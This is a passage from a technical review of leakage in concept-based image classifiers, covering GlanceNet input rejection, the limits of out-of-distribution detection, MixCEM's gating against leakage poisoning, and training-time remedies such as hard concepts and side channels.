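Marconato and colleagues accept that encoders will have hidden dependences like the one on position, and try to detect the inputs that would expose them. Their model, the GlanceNet, compares each input with the training data before giving a label. Its main advantage is that nobody has to know in advance which factor will start to vary.

### How a GlanceNet rejects an input

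A GlanceNet is a concept-based classifier built around a variational autoencoder. An autoencoder's encoder compresses an image into a few internal variables, and its decoder reconstructs the image from them. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder gives a mean and a variance for each variable instead of a single value, so each image corresponds to a small cloud of points in the space of these variables.

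Marconato and colleagues divide the internal variables into two groups. The first contains the concept scores, which are the only input to the label predictor, a single linear layer. The second contains whatever else the decoder needs to redraw the image. In the digit test, the model had two concept scores, for "is 4" and "is 5", and eight variables used only for redrawing.

Training maximises

E[log p(x | z) + log p(y | z_J)] − β KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z | y)) − γΩ

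The first term is higher when the decoder redraws the image x well from the internal variables z, and the second is higher when the concept scores z_J predict the label y. Ω is the concept loss. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the image's cloud is from the Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution for its class, whose centre μ_y is the class prototype. The KL term pulls images of the same class towards their prototype. The weights β and γ are set by hand.

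After training, the developer uses the training images to set two kinds of threshold:

- The distance threshold η_y is the radius around prototype μ_y that contains 95% of the training images of class y.
- The reconstruction threshold η_r is the redrawing error that 95% of all training images stay within.

Writing x̂ for the redrawn image, the model accepts a new input only if

‖x − x̂‖² < η_r, and ‖z − μ_y‖ < η_y for at least one class y.

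Each check excludes about 5% of the training images, so the model accepts between about 90% and 95% of them, depending on how many images fail both checks. New images of the same kind may fail these checks somewhat more often, because networks tend to reconstruct their training images more accurately than new ones.

Marconato and colleagues illustrate the two checks with a model trained on 4s and 5s. It rejects a 3 because the 3 lands far from both prototypes, and an 8 because the decoder, which has only learned to draw 4s and 5s, reconstructs it badly.

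The method comes from open-set recognition, the study of classifiers that can reject an input as belonging to none of their classes. Sun and colleagues developed the original version in *Conditional Gaussian Distribution Learning for Open Set Recognition* (2020), measuring distance relative to how much a class normally varies along each variable. A GlanceNet uses a plain sphere instead, which could matter for leakage. Suppose images of one class typically vary by 1 on the first score and by 0.01 on the second. A shift of 0.2 on the second score is twenty times the normal variation and could easily reveal a hidden factor, but a sphere of radius 2 would still contain it, so the reconstruction check has to catch it.

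### Results in the two leakage tests

The GlanceNet rejected about 85% of the unseen digits. Leakage was about 2%, compared with about 30% for the same model without its rejection step. In the moved-shape test, the GlanceNet rejected almost all the shapes, and leakage fell from 98% to a negligible level. The reconstruction threshold accounted for most of these rejections, presumably because a decoder trained only on centred shapes cannot reconstruct one in a corner.

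These figures depend on how the researchers counted rejected inputs. They gave each one a random label, which is right half the time. If a is the share of inputs that the model accepts, then

accuracy = a × (accuracy on accepted inputs) + (1 − a) × ½

and, by the leakage formula used in these tests,

leakage = a × (leakage among accepted inputs).

For the digits, a is about 0.15 and total leakage is about 0.02, so leakage among the accepted digits was roughly 13%. This means the parity classifier judged their parity correctly about 57% of the time. The 13% is approximate because both inputs are rounded. It may also understate how much parity information the scores contain, because the parity classifier learned from all the unseen digits rather than only the accepted ones.

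A fall in measured leakage is weak evidence by itself that a model recognises unfamiliar inputs. A model that rejected 85% of inputs at random would also have reduced leakage from 30% to 4.5%, and a model that rejected everything would have had no leakage at all. The difference in acceptance rates is better evidence, since they were about 15% for unseen digits and at least 90% for the training images.

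Rejection does not remove the information from the encoder. Marconato and colleagues write that the GlanceNet's scores for moved shapes imply substantial leakage. Anyone who takes the encoder and skips the checks can use that information. A GlanceNet leaks as much with its rejection step as without it under the 2023 definition, which depends only on the scores.

This is a problem when an encoder is reused, which is the situation the two tests most resemble. If a factor that was constant in the first hospital's X-rays is different in a second hospital's, the second hospital can either keep the checks and have most of its cases rejected, or drop the checks and let the leakage return.

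### Leakage on inputs that look familiar

The experiments with random concepts and with three independent numbers produced leakage on data from the training distribution. A GlanceNet's thresholds are set to accept at least 90% of such data, so rejection can do little about this leakage. Some newer models leak on familiar inputs by design. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues describe how concept embedding models and several others let information bypass the concepts to stay accurate when the concept list is incomplete. Rejecting unfamiliar inputs would not close that bypass for the inputs the model accepts.

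Changes in correlation are also hard to catch. As in the webbed-feet example, they can leave every single photograph looking familiar.

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved that if the familiar and unfamiliar distributions overlap, a detector of unfamiliar inputs trained only on familiar data cannot in general approach the best possible accuracy as its training set grows. When both distributions can produce the same image, the best decision depends on how often each one does so, and the training data give no information about the unfamiliar distribution.

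A developer could look for a change across a whole batch of inputs instead of judging them one by one, but even this seems difficult when there are spurious correlations. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares methods that predict how well a model will perform on new, unlabelled data. The methods failed on datasets whose groups combined a category with a strongly correlated attribute. When the researchers instead formed groups by category alone, without a strong spurious correlation, the methods no longer failed, and predicted and actual performance had average rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.79, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The spurious correlation therefore seems to be a large part of the problem, not just the change in group sizes.

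### Inputs close to the training data

The 15% of unseen digits that passed both checks presumably looked enough like 4s or 5s. Recent work suggests that larger networks reduce this problem without removing it.

A distance check can only use differences that the encoder has learned to represent. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used distances between its internal features to detect dogs. The AUC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the training did not require the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. Similarly, training an encoder to find bone spurs does not require it to represent metal implants, so the features of a knee with an implant could be close to those of ordinary knees.

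Li and colleagues also tested much larger networks, using unfamiliar images chosen to resemble the familiar ones. For each network, they trained a linear classifier on features from both kinds of image, whereas real detectors have no unfamiliar images to train on. Even with the features of DINOv2, a very large network trained on internet-scale data, the linear classifier's AUC was more than 0.05 short of perfect. They call this shortfall irreducible, but that is a little too strong because a nonlinear classifier might do better. Real detectors did considerably worse than the linear classifier, mainly because they were built without information about which features would matter.

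The reconstruction check does not rely only on features that help with classification. However, other models that learn to generate images can fail to recognise unfamiliar ones. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained several kinds of generative model on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles. They measured the likelihood each model assigned to new images, expecting it to be lower for unfamiliar ones. The table gives Glow's results in bits per dimension, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

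| Training data | New images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.464 | House numbers: 2.389 |
| Pictures of clothing | 2.958 | Handwritten digits: 1.833 |

Glow assigned higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to the kind of photograph it had been trained on, and variational autoencoders had the same fault. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to the photographs.

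A GlanceNet does not use likelihood to reject inputs, so this result does not apply to it directly. But a variational autoencoder's likelihood estimate combines how well it redraws an image with how close the image's cloud is to the expected distribution. A GlanceNet checks these separately, which looks like an advantage because a good result on one cannot make up for a bad result on the other. In Glow, one part of the likelihood was slightly lower for house numbers, as it should be, but another part was so much higher that it outweighed the first. Still, Marconato and colleagues tested rejection only on unseen digits and moved shapes, not on pairs of datasets like these.

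A likelihood detector can fail even if its model of the familiar data is perfect. In an example from Li and colleagues, each input is a single number. Familiar values have a mean of 0 and unfamiliar values a mean of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The correct model of the familiar data assigns the same low likelihood to −2 and 2, although 2 is much more typical of the unfamiliar data. It ranks a random familiar value as more likely than a random unfamiliar one about 86% of the time. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, assigns lower likelihoods to larger numbers and ranks 92% of such pairs correctly.

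The ideal detector would use the ratio p(x | unfamiliar)/p(x | familiar), but the numerator is unknown. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, showed that likelihood is the best possible detector if unfamiliar inputs are spread uniformly, because the numerator is then constant. Real unfamiliar inputs, such as X-rays from a new machine, are rarely spread uniformly.

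This problem has remained unsolved since 2018. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) takes it as a starting point and lists five corrections from earlier work, including adjustments for image complexity. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) reports that likelihoods from diffusion models, a newer kind of image generator, have the same limitation. Most diffusion-based detectors use reconstruction error instead, as GlanceNets do.

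Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detection can be unlearnable even if no input belongs to both the familiar and unfamiliar distributions. It becomes learnable if every unfamiliar input is more than some fixed distance τ from every familiar one. A detector can then safely accept anything within τ of a training example, and with enough examples this covers almost all familiar inputs.

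Many hidden factors leave no such gap. A shape can move away from the centre in tiny steps, and the first step outside the training range produces an image almost identical to a familiar one. Rejection was near-perfect in the version of the moved-shape test with shapes in two opposite corners, but this was an easy case because the unfamiliar inputs were about as far from the training data as they could be. Fang and colleagues likewise found that detection is learnable for images that clearly differ from the training data in both content and style, but they advise against expecting one detector to work everywhere.

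### Unfamiliar objects on familiar backgrounds

Spurious correlations affect detectors as well as concept encoders. Ming, Yin and Li (*On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, 2021) trained classifiers on Waterbirds, varying how often the background matched the type of bird, and tested detection on pictures of land and water from another collection. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the detector wrongly accepted 60% of these pictures when the background matched half the time (no correlation) and 74% when it matched 90% of the time. The results varied considerably between training runs, but other datasets showed the same trend. The classifiers seem to have relied on the background, since they labelled 94% of the unfamiliar water scenes as waterbirds.

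Measuring distances between features helped mainly when both the background and the content were unfamiliar. With backgrounds that matched 70% of the time, it reduced the share of missed images from 48% to 1% when both were new. For the land and water scenes, it reduced the share only from 75% to 69%.

This is a concern for GlanceNets because a single prototype per class will mainly reflect the most common background. To address this, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues designed a detector called SPROD (*Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2025). It finds training images that lie closer to another class's prototype than to their own, such as waterbirds on land. It then gives these images separate prototypes, regroups the class around them, and rejects inputs that are far from every prototype.

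They compared it with 11 other detectors on five datasets with strong correlations. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images that three of the detectors missed, again with thresholds that accept 95% of familiar images.

| Familiar classes | Unfamiliar images | Classifier confidence | Distance to nearest training images | SPROD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds and landbirds | Land and water scenes | 87.9% | 4.8% | 4.7% |
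| Faces by hair colour | Bald men | 98.7% | 94.4% | 93.7% |
| Urban and country cars | Typical surroundings without the car | 97.3% | 42.5% | 19.0% |
| 24 kinds of animal | Two other kinds | 83.8% | 79.9% | 70.1% |
| 100 ImageNet classes | Only the features that accompany each class | 74.1% | 70.4% | 58.0% |
| Average | | 88.4% | 58.4% | 49.1% |

SPROD had the best average of the 12 detectors but missed about half of the unfamiliar images. Results ranged from excellent on the bird backgrounds to almost useless on bald men, whose photographs differ little from the training photographs except in the hair. Zohrabi and colleagues also found that further training of the underlying network on Waterbirds generally made detection worse. A concept encoder normally gets this kind of training on its own data, with whatever correlations the data contains. But neither group tested a concept-based classifier,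 and a GlanceNet's reconstruction check might catch some of the images these detectors missed.

### Rejecting inputs that the model could handle

Strict thresholds can also reject many familiar inputs, a problem the leakage tests did not measure. Suppose a hospital processes 1,000 X-rays, of which 20 are unfamiliar, and its model rejects 85% of unfamiliar inputs and 10% of familiar ones. The model would reject 17 unfamiliar X-rays and 98 familiar ones, so about 85% of the rejected X-rays would be familiar. It would also accept the other three unfamiliar X-rays.

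Some unfamiliar inputs also have good answers. In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of shift. In a covariate shift, inputs look different but their relationship to the correct answers stays the same, as when a dog appears in a raincoat. A semantic shift changes that relationship, typically because new classes appear, as when a classifier of cats and dogs receives a picture of a fox. They argue that a model should generalise under covariate shift and reject inputs under semantic shift.

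By that standard, a GlanceNet rejects too many moved shapes. Moving a square to the corner doesn't change its shape, size or rotation, so an encoder that ignored position would describe it correctly.

Li and colleagues make a similar point about medical images from different hospitals, where users usually want a model that copes with the change instead of just flagging it. They also found that these two goals can conflict. A popular way to improve detection is to train a classifier to be uncertain about a collection of unfamiliar images. This made most new classes easier to detect, but it reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of familiar classes. GlanceNets do not use this method, so they avoid this loss of accuracy.

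### After a rejection

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues left GlanceNets out of their comparison of concept-based models because a GlanceNet offers no way to continue after it rejects an input, even though a person may still be able to help. For example, a radiologist can often read a noisy X-ray that confuses the model, and could correct the concept scores in a standard CBM. A GlanceNet rejects the X-ray, so the radiologist cannot make those corrections.

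The objection is valid for the published design, but part of the problem looks fixable. A GlanceNet's label predictor uses only the concept scores. If the radiologist replaces all of them with correct values, the label no longer depends on the image, so a poor reconstruction is no reason to withhold it. Partial corrections are harder, because the remaining scores still come from an encoder working on an unfamiliar image. Instead of rejecting the input, a model could gradually reduce the influence of suspect information, as MixCEM does.

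Garov and Chaudhuri call detecting unfamiliar inputs and declining to classify them the simplest response to the problem. Rejecting inputs outright is easiest to justify where mistakes do serious harm. In the hospital example, suppose the model grades familiar knees correctly and gets half of the unfamiliar ones wrong. Rejection then prevents 8.5 wrong grades on average and sends 115 X-rays to a radiologist, so it is worthwhile if preventing one wrong grade is worth more than about 14 readings. Preventing a missed diagnosis could easily justify that much work, but preventing an error in sorting holiday photographs would not.

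## When leaked information makes predictions fail on unfamiliar inputs

Several recent concept-based classifiers may not grade an unfamiliar X-ray any better after a radiologist corrects their concepts, even if she corrects every one. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute this poor generalisation to leaked information, an effect called leakage poisoning. Marconato and colleagues had argued the reverse in 2022, that poor generalisation causes leakage.

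### Why correcting every concept may not be enough

A CEM uses the image x to compute two vectors for each concept j, one for "present" and one for "absent". It then mixes them according to the predicted probability pⱼ that the concept is present. In Park's notation, the result is

eⱼ(x) = pⱼ(x) eⱼ⁺(x) + (1 − pⱼ(x)) eⱼ⁻(x)

If a user confirms that a bird has a striped chest, pⱼ becomes 1 and the label predictor receives eⱼ⁺(x). This vector still depends on the photograph, so it can also carry information about other features, such as the beak. That information helps when the concept list is too short and the photograph resembles the training data. But if the photograph is noisy, the vector may be unlike any that the label predictor was trained on, even after the user's correction. A hybrid CBM has a similar weakness, because a user can overwrite its concept scores but not the unlabelled numbers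 beside them.

Suppose a label predictor adds 2 for a striped chest or subtracts 2 for a plain one, then adds a leaked quantity that stays between −1 and 1 on training images. It predicts "species A" if the total is positive. If noise pushes the leaked quantity to −5, a striped bird gets a total of −3 and the predictor rejects species A, even though the user has correctly confirmed the stripes.

A plain CBM avoids this because a user's corrections replace its scores with constants that are the same for noisy and clear photographs.

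Results on CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, show the difference. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues defined each label as a combination of eight facial attributes but gave the models only six of them as concepts. The table gives label accuracy in percent. IntCEM is the CEM variant trained to respond well to corrections, and MixCEM is their own model.

| Model | Clear images, no corrections | Clear images, all six corrected | Noisy images, no corrections | Noisy images, all six corrected |
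|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CBM | 24.2 | 40.2 | 10.7 | 40.2 |
| Hybrid CBM | 35.4 | 36.4 | 10.7 | 10.9 |
| CEM | 34.9 | 54.8 | 6.5 | 11.8 |
| IntCEM | 36.9 | 68.8 | 9.5 | 33.2 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 31.7 | 63.0 | 12.9 | 63.0 |
| MixCEM | 35.5 | 69.2 | 11.8 | 62.5 |

Corrections raised the CEM's accuracy by 20 points on clear images but by only 5 on noisy ones, where it reached just 12% after all the corrections. The six concepts alone allow at least 63%, because the probabilistic CBM reached that level using vectors that are the same for every image. The extra information must therefore have harmed the CEM's predictions on noisy images. If the noise had merely removed the useful extra information, accuracy would have fallen only to the level that the concepts allow.

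The hybrid CBM seems to have a different problem. Corrections hardly helped it even on clear images, which suggests that its label predictor made little use of the concepts.

### Bounded intervenability

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a minimum standard for corrections, which they call bounded intervenability. Let S be the set of corrected concepts, c_S their true values, and I(x, S, c_S)_y the model's prediction for the correct label y after the corrections. For any choice of S and any test distribution, the standard requires

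E_test[ I(x, S, c_S)_y ] ≥ E_data[ P(y | c_S) ]

The left side averages over the test inputs, and the right side averages over the real data distribution. In words, a corrected model should be at least as accurate as the best possible classifier given only the corrected concepts.

The formula is slightly weaker than its description in words. Suppose that 70% of birds with certain concept values belong to species A and 30% to species B. The best classifier always predicts A and is right 70% of the time. The right side of the formula instead averages the probability of the true species, which gives 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. The experiments use the stricter version, in which the classifier picks the most probable label.

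The phrase "any test distribution" also makes the standard too strict. If all later birds with those concept values belonged to species B, a classifier that had learned the original proportions would always be wrong. The standard makes more sense for shifts such as noise, which change how inputs look but not which labels go with which concepts.

This standard conflicts with high accuracy when the concept set is incomplete. If the concepts do not determine the label, the model needs other information from the image, even after a user has corrected every concept. But corrections work reliably on unfamiliar images only if they replace whatever has become unfamiliar with values like those the label predictor was trained on. A plain CBM does this but loses the extra information, while a CEM keeps the extra information along with the risk of poisoning.

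Using constants does not guarantee bounded intervenability either. The plain CBM scored 40% on the faces both with and without noise, well below the estimated bound of 55%. One likely reason is that its label predictor had learned during joint training to use information leaked through the soft scores, and the corrections removed that information.

### How MixCEM limits the leak

MixCEM, short for Mixture of Concept Embeddings Model, tries to let extra information through only when the image looks familiar. It gives each concept i a fixed vector c̄ᵢ⁺ for "present", shared by all images, and adds a residual rᵢ⁺(x) computed from the image:

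cᵢ⁺ = c̄ᵢ⁺ + (1 − H(pᵢ)) rᵢ⁺(x)

The vector for "absent" has the same form. H is the entropy of the concept prediction in bits, which is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when pᵢ is 0.5:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The factor 1 − H(p) works as a gate. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues chose it because a CEM's concept predictions were much less certain on noisy bird photographs than on clear ones.

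For p = 0.99, the entropy is 0.081, so the gate lets through about 92% of the residual. For p = 0.6, the entropy is 0.971 and only about 3% gets through. In the striped-chest example, a leaked quantity of −5 would shrink to about −0.15 at p = 0.6, and the confirmed stripes would outweigh it. At p = 0.99 it would shrink only to about −4.6, and the answer would still be wrong.

MixCEM then mixes the two vectors as a CEM does. A user's correction replaces pᵢ only in this mixing step, while the gate still uses the uncertainty of the original prediction. If the gate used the corrected value, every correction would set the entropy to zero and let the whole residual through.

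The training loss has three parts:

L_task(y, ŷ) + λ_c L_concept(c, p) + λ_p L_task(y, f(c̄))

The label loss and the concept loss are the same as in ordinary joint training. The last part of the loss is the label loss when the label predictor f receives only the fixed vectors, selected using the true concept labels. It trains f to predict labels without residuals, so that the model can still predict them when the gate closes.

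Training also sets residuals to zero at random, with a probability between 10% and 90% depending on the dataset. In use, the model averages 50 predictions, made with different residuals set to zero.

After training, a calibration step adjusts the concept probabilities to match how often the predictions are right. For each concept, it replaces the logit z with az + b, choosing a and b on held-out data. If a were 0.5 and b were 0, a probability of 0.99 would become 0.91, and the gate would let through 56% of the residual instead of 92%.

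In tests on a reduced version of the bird data, the dropping probability made little difference unless it was 100%, but a small λ_p made corrections less effective on both clear and noisy images. Corrections still worked well with λ_c set to zero. The last part of the loss therefore seems to account for much of the corrections' effectiveness. These tests did not remove the entropy gate alone, so its contribution is unclear.

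### Results with noise and other shifts

Besides the faces, the experiments used the bird photographs, CIFAR-10 and AwA2, which contains photographs of 50 kinds of animal with 85 concepts. The researchers made incomplete versions of two datasets, keeping a quarter of the bird concepts and nine of the animal concepts, including "stripes", "flippers" and "fierce". In the main test, they changed up to 10% of the colour values in each image to the maximum or minimum. They compared MixCEM with seven other concept-based designs and simulated an expert by entering true concept values in random order.

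The paper reports an improvement of up to about 48% over CEM on the incomplete animal data, measured in percentage points. With all nine concepts corrected on noisy images, MixCEM reached 83.7% accuracy and CEM about 35.5%, a relative improvement of about 136%. On the faces, the gap was slightly larger, at 51 points.

Without corrections, MixCEM and CEM did about equally badly on the noisy animal images, scoring 16.7% and 17.4%. MixCEM's large advantage on these images therefore depends on someone correcting the concepts. Even with corrections, it did not reach the 98% that the same corrections gave on clear images.

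At 5% noise on the incomplete bird data, MixCEM's accuracy without corrections was 29.69%, against 24.08% for CEM. Both models get about 74.5% on clear images, so MixCEM prevented only a small part of the loss. At noise levels above 10%, its accuracy without corrections was about the same as that of the other models.

MixCEM's advantage with corrections also appeared on blurred, rotated and rescaled images. On images shrunk to a quarter of their size, it was up to about 20 points more accurate than CEM and IntCEM after all the corrections.

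In a harder test, models trained on handwritten digits were tested on digits from photographs of house numbers. They had to judge whether the sum of 11 digits exceeded a quarter of the maximum, with only five of the digits labelled as concepts. With all five concepts corrected, MixCEM's AUC was about 31 points above CEM's, 7 above IntCEM's and 3 above the probabilistic CBM's. The gap with CEM overstates the effect of poisoning, because the researchers struggled to get CEMs to perform well on this task at all. The gap with the probabilistic CBM better indicates how much MixCEM gained from extra information, because a fully corrected probabilistic CBM uses none.

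Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argue that MixCEM benefits from leaked information even on unfamiliar images, because it exceeded the bound on the faces and the incomplete animal data. The result on the faces does not support this, because MixCEM's 62.5% was no better than the 63% that the probabilistic CBM reached from the concepts alone. The 55% bound, which comes from a small network trained to predict labels from the same concepts, must therefore be too low. On the incomplete animal data, MixCEM reached 84% and the probabilistic CBM about 76%, which is much better evidence that some of the extra information remained useful.

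### Where the protection fails

On noisy CIFAR-10 images, MixCEM fell below the bound as soon as corrections began. With 20% of the concepts corrected, its accuracy was 48.8%, against a bound of 63.9%. With all of them corrected, it was 88.9%, against 91.3%. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute this to mistakes in the concept labels, which came from CLIP. Those mistakes may explain why the plain CBM also fell below the bound, but it had the same labels and still did better than MixCEM at every reported level of correction from 20% upwards.

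A more basic weakness is that the gate uses uncertainty to detect unfamiliar inputs. Suppose an X-ray shows a metal implant and the model wrongly gives "bone spur" a probability of 0.01. The gate lets through 92% of the residual, and it stays open after the radiologist corrects the concept. Such confident errors seem likely for some inputs, because Montero and colleagues found that encoders tend to place unfamiliar combinations close to familiar ones. Calibration may not help, since the held-out data resemble the training data and cannot show how confident the model should be on other kinds of input. The gate can also close on a familiar image in which a concept is hard to see, where the extra information would have been useful.

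Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues acknowledge that an expert must be able to recognise a concept to correct it. Their example, in their poster, is a chicken in flight, which is unusual but easy for a person to describe. Heavy noise could hide the concepts from people too, and the leaked information would then continue to affect the label.

Real users will also correct fewer concepts than the simulated expert did. In the user studies by Bogani and colleagues, many participants never edited a concept, although the researchers showed them only six to limit the mental effort, compared with 112 in the full bird data. A variant called MixIntCEM reduces this problem by learning which concepts to ask about. On the bird data, this worked much better than correcting concepts in random order.

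Skirzyński and colleagues found that fixed vectors also have a weakness in the robot benchmark. A probabilistic CBM learns its vectors for "present" and "absent" by matching them to its concept detector. If the detector cannot recognise a concept, the two vectors end up nearly identical, so correcting the concept can hardly change the label. Unfamiliar leaked information can also be useless rather than harmful, as with the foot shapes that the CEM encoded but hardly used.

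Other models from 2026 keep the path that makes poisoning possible. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) extends CEMs with sub-concepts, such as "apple" under "fruit". When a user confirms the broader concept, the model keeps a vector computed from the image because that vector also contains information about the sub-concepts. Park adds hidden classes to a CEM, so that correcting one concept also updates the others. This improved the calibration of concept probabilities on the bird photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which would be useful for a gate like MixCEM's. But Park's model still computes its "present" and "absent" vectors from the image, so an unfamiliar image could spoil them even after a correction.

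## Removing leakage during training, and what it costs

Rejection and gating leave the extra information in the encoder and are meant to limit the harm it does on unfamiliar inputs. Other remedies change the training so that the encoder keeps extra information out of its scores or the label predictor does not learn to use it. They can change the labels, the data, the channel between encoder and label predictor, or the loss. Researchers have mostly tested these remedies on data like the training data. When the concept list is incomplete, removing leakage tends to lower accuracy.

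### More labels and better disentanglement

Marconato and colleagues designed GlanceNets partly to make each concept score match one generative factor, a property they call alignment. A score is aligned if it depends on one factor only and always rises, or always falls, as that factor increases. To measure this, they fit a linear model that predicts the true factors from the scores, then check how far each score's weights are spread across factors:

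alignment = 1 − Σⱼ ρⱼHⱼ

Hⱼ is the entropy of score j's weights, scaled to be 0 if all the weight is on one factor and 1 if it is spread evenly. ρⱼ is score j's share of the total weight. With two factors, a score with 90% of its weight on one and 10% on the other has an entropy of 0.47. If every score were like this, alignment would be 0.53.

"GlanceNets: Interpretable, Leak-proof Concept-based Models" compared GlanceNets with CBMs on dSprites, pictures of objects held by a robot arm, and photographs of celebrities. Each dataset was tested with five proportions of the training examples labelled, from 1% to 100%. GlanceNets had better alignment in 13 of the 15 comparisons and similar label accuracy in 14. The alignment gap was as large as 15 points on dSprites and almost 8 points on fully labelled faces. With 1% of examples labelled, both kinds of model were already well aligned on the two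 artificial datasets but poorly aligned on the faces.

These comparisons used ordinary test images. On shifted images, GlanceNets without their rejection step leaked about as much as CBMs in the digit test and more in the moved-shape test. The two results are compatible because alignment compares the scores only with labelled factors. In the two artificial datasets, every factor varied and was labelled, so the scores could not reflect a hidden factor. An encoder trained on centred shapes could be perfectly aligned with shape, size and rotation and still respond to position once the shapes moved.

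Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023) tested a related method on shifted data in *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*. They added a loss that pushes apart the internal features of images with different concept values, and their network also predicts the label directly from the layer that produces the concepts. It reached 84.1% accuracy on ordinary bird photographs, compared with 80.1% for a joint CBM, and they report that it beat ordinary networks under all the shifts they tried. But high accuracy after a shift does not show that the concept scores leak less. The extra label loss might even add leakage, since Saralajew and colleagues found that training on the species label put more species information into the concept scores.

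### Varying the hidden factors

If leakage comes from factors that never changed in training, an obvious remedy is to vary them during training. The encoder in the earlier example adds 0.2(p − 0.5) to each shape score, where p is the horizontal position. When every shape is in the centre, this term is zero and adds no error. When shapes are spread evenly from left to right, it adds 0.2²/12, or about 0.0033, to the average squared error of each score, so training now favours an encoder that ignores position.

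The hidden factor must also vary independently of the concepts, or the concept loss may favour an encoder that uses that factor. A hospital would therefore have to identify the X-ray machine as a factor, then obtain X-rays of every severity from every machine.

Even then, training only weakly discourages the classifier from using the factor. With 0.01 in place of 0.2, the extra term would add only about 0.000008 to the error, yet a linear classifier could still tell left from right perfectly. This may be why standard CBMs retained 7% and 21% of the information about two unrelated factors that had varied throughout training. Varying a hidden factor probably reduces large dependences on it more than small ones.

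Identifiability results offer a stronger guarantee by stating conditions under which the data determine the right encoder, apart from harmless differences such as the order and scale of its outputs. Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, start from an encoder that already separates the factors in this sense. Each output depends on one factor, but the matching between outputs and concepts is unknown. They find the matching from a few labelled examples, using a regression that favours explaining each concept by a single output. They prove that the matching is correct with high probability if there are enough labels and the outputs are not too strongly correlated. The number of labels needed grows only logarithmically with the number of factors.

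The conditions are demanding:

- The input must reveal every factor, because the proof assumes that one could in principle recover all of them from the image.
- In the simplest linear case, the correlation between any two outputs must be below 1/14, or about 0.07. The method still worked at higher correlations in experiments.
- Someone must first obtain an encoder that separates the factors. Methods for this usually need more than labelled photographs, such as sequences over time, records of deliberate changes to the scene, or assumptions about how the factors are distributed.

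The guarantee also does not cover a factor that never varies in training. Identifiability means that encoders which explain the training inputs equally well must agree, but if every training shape is centred, an encoder that ignores position explains the inputs as well as one that uses it.

An output can be paired with the right concept and still predict it inaccurately. In Fokkema and colleagues' experiment on images of objects with changing position, rotation and lighting, the linear version paired every output correctly when given 1,000 labels, but the paired outputs explained only 43–47% of the variation in the true factors. The experiment did not evaluate leakage on shifted images.

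### Hard concepts and a declared side channel

Independent training keeps the label predictor from learning to use extra information encoded in the concept scores, but that information may remain available to a new predictor fitted to them later. Hard concepts limit how much information the label predictor can receive, but they usually lower accuracy.

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, traced this loss of accuracy to two causes, one of which is that a CBM predicts each concept separately. Suppose an animal has either fur or scales, and the image makes each equally likely. Separate predictions give a 25% chance that the animal has both and a 25% chance that it has neither. Their model instead predicts the concepts in sequence, basing each prediction on the image and the concepts already predicted. It samples 200 complete lists of yes/no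 concept values this way and averages the resulting label predictions.

The table gives their results on the bird photographs, where the concept list was complete.

| Model | All 112 concepts correct | Species correct |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent training | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, joint training, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint training, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard, concepts predicted separately | 68.0% | 79.5% |
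| Hard, concepts predicted in sequence | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The soft model with λ = 0.01 named most species correctly but almost never got a bird's full list of concepts right. The sequential hard model was within a point of the best soft model. When the researchers corrected concepts, the hard models improved, but the soft models trained sequentially or jointly got worse.

The last row does not isolate the effect of hardness, because the hard models had a two-layer label predictor and the soft models a linear one. Also, with species-level concept labels, a model that recognises the species from the first few concepts can fill in the rest, which would explain why the two figures in that row are almost equal. The sequential model's gains were much smaller on hospital records, where the task was to predict a score used to warn of deterioration. It got every concept right for 41.0% of records,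 compared with 38.7% for most of the other models.

The other cause is an incomplete concept list. Havasi and colleagues add a side channel of unlabelled yes/no values, 100 of them for the birds, which the model learns for itself. A small extra network estimates these values from the concepts alone, so a user can switch the channel off and get a prediction that depends only on named concepts. The same device estimates how complete the list is:

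completeness = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

If the concepts supply 1.5 bits about the label and the concepts and image together supply 2, completeness is 0.75.

The hard model with its side channel on was as accurate as a soft joint model trained on the same incomplete list of concepts. Turning the channel off reduced its accuracy to that of a hard model without one. Corrections remained effective, although earlier researchers had worried that the model would put the label in the side channel and ignore the concepts. The main drawback was the extra computation. In the reported timings, training took between five and six times as long as for a soft model on the bird data, and about 19 times as long on the hospital records.

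Some developers may want to keep soft values because they express uncertainty. In *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) propose computing these values by Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats a prediction with random parts of the network switched off. This is meant to keep the values from carrying leaked information.

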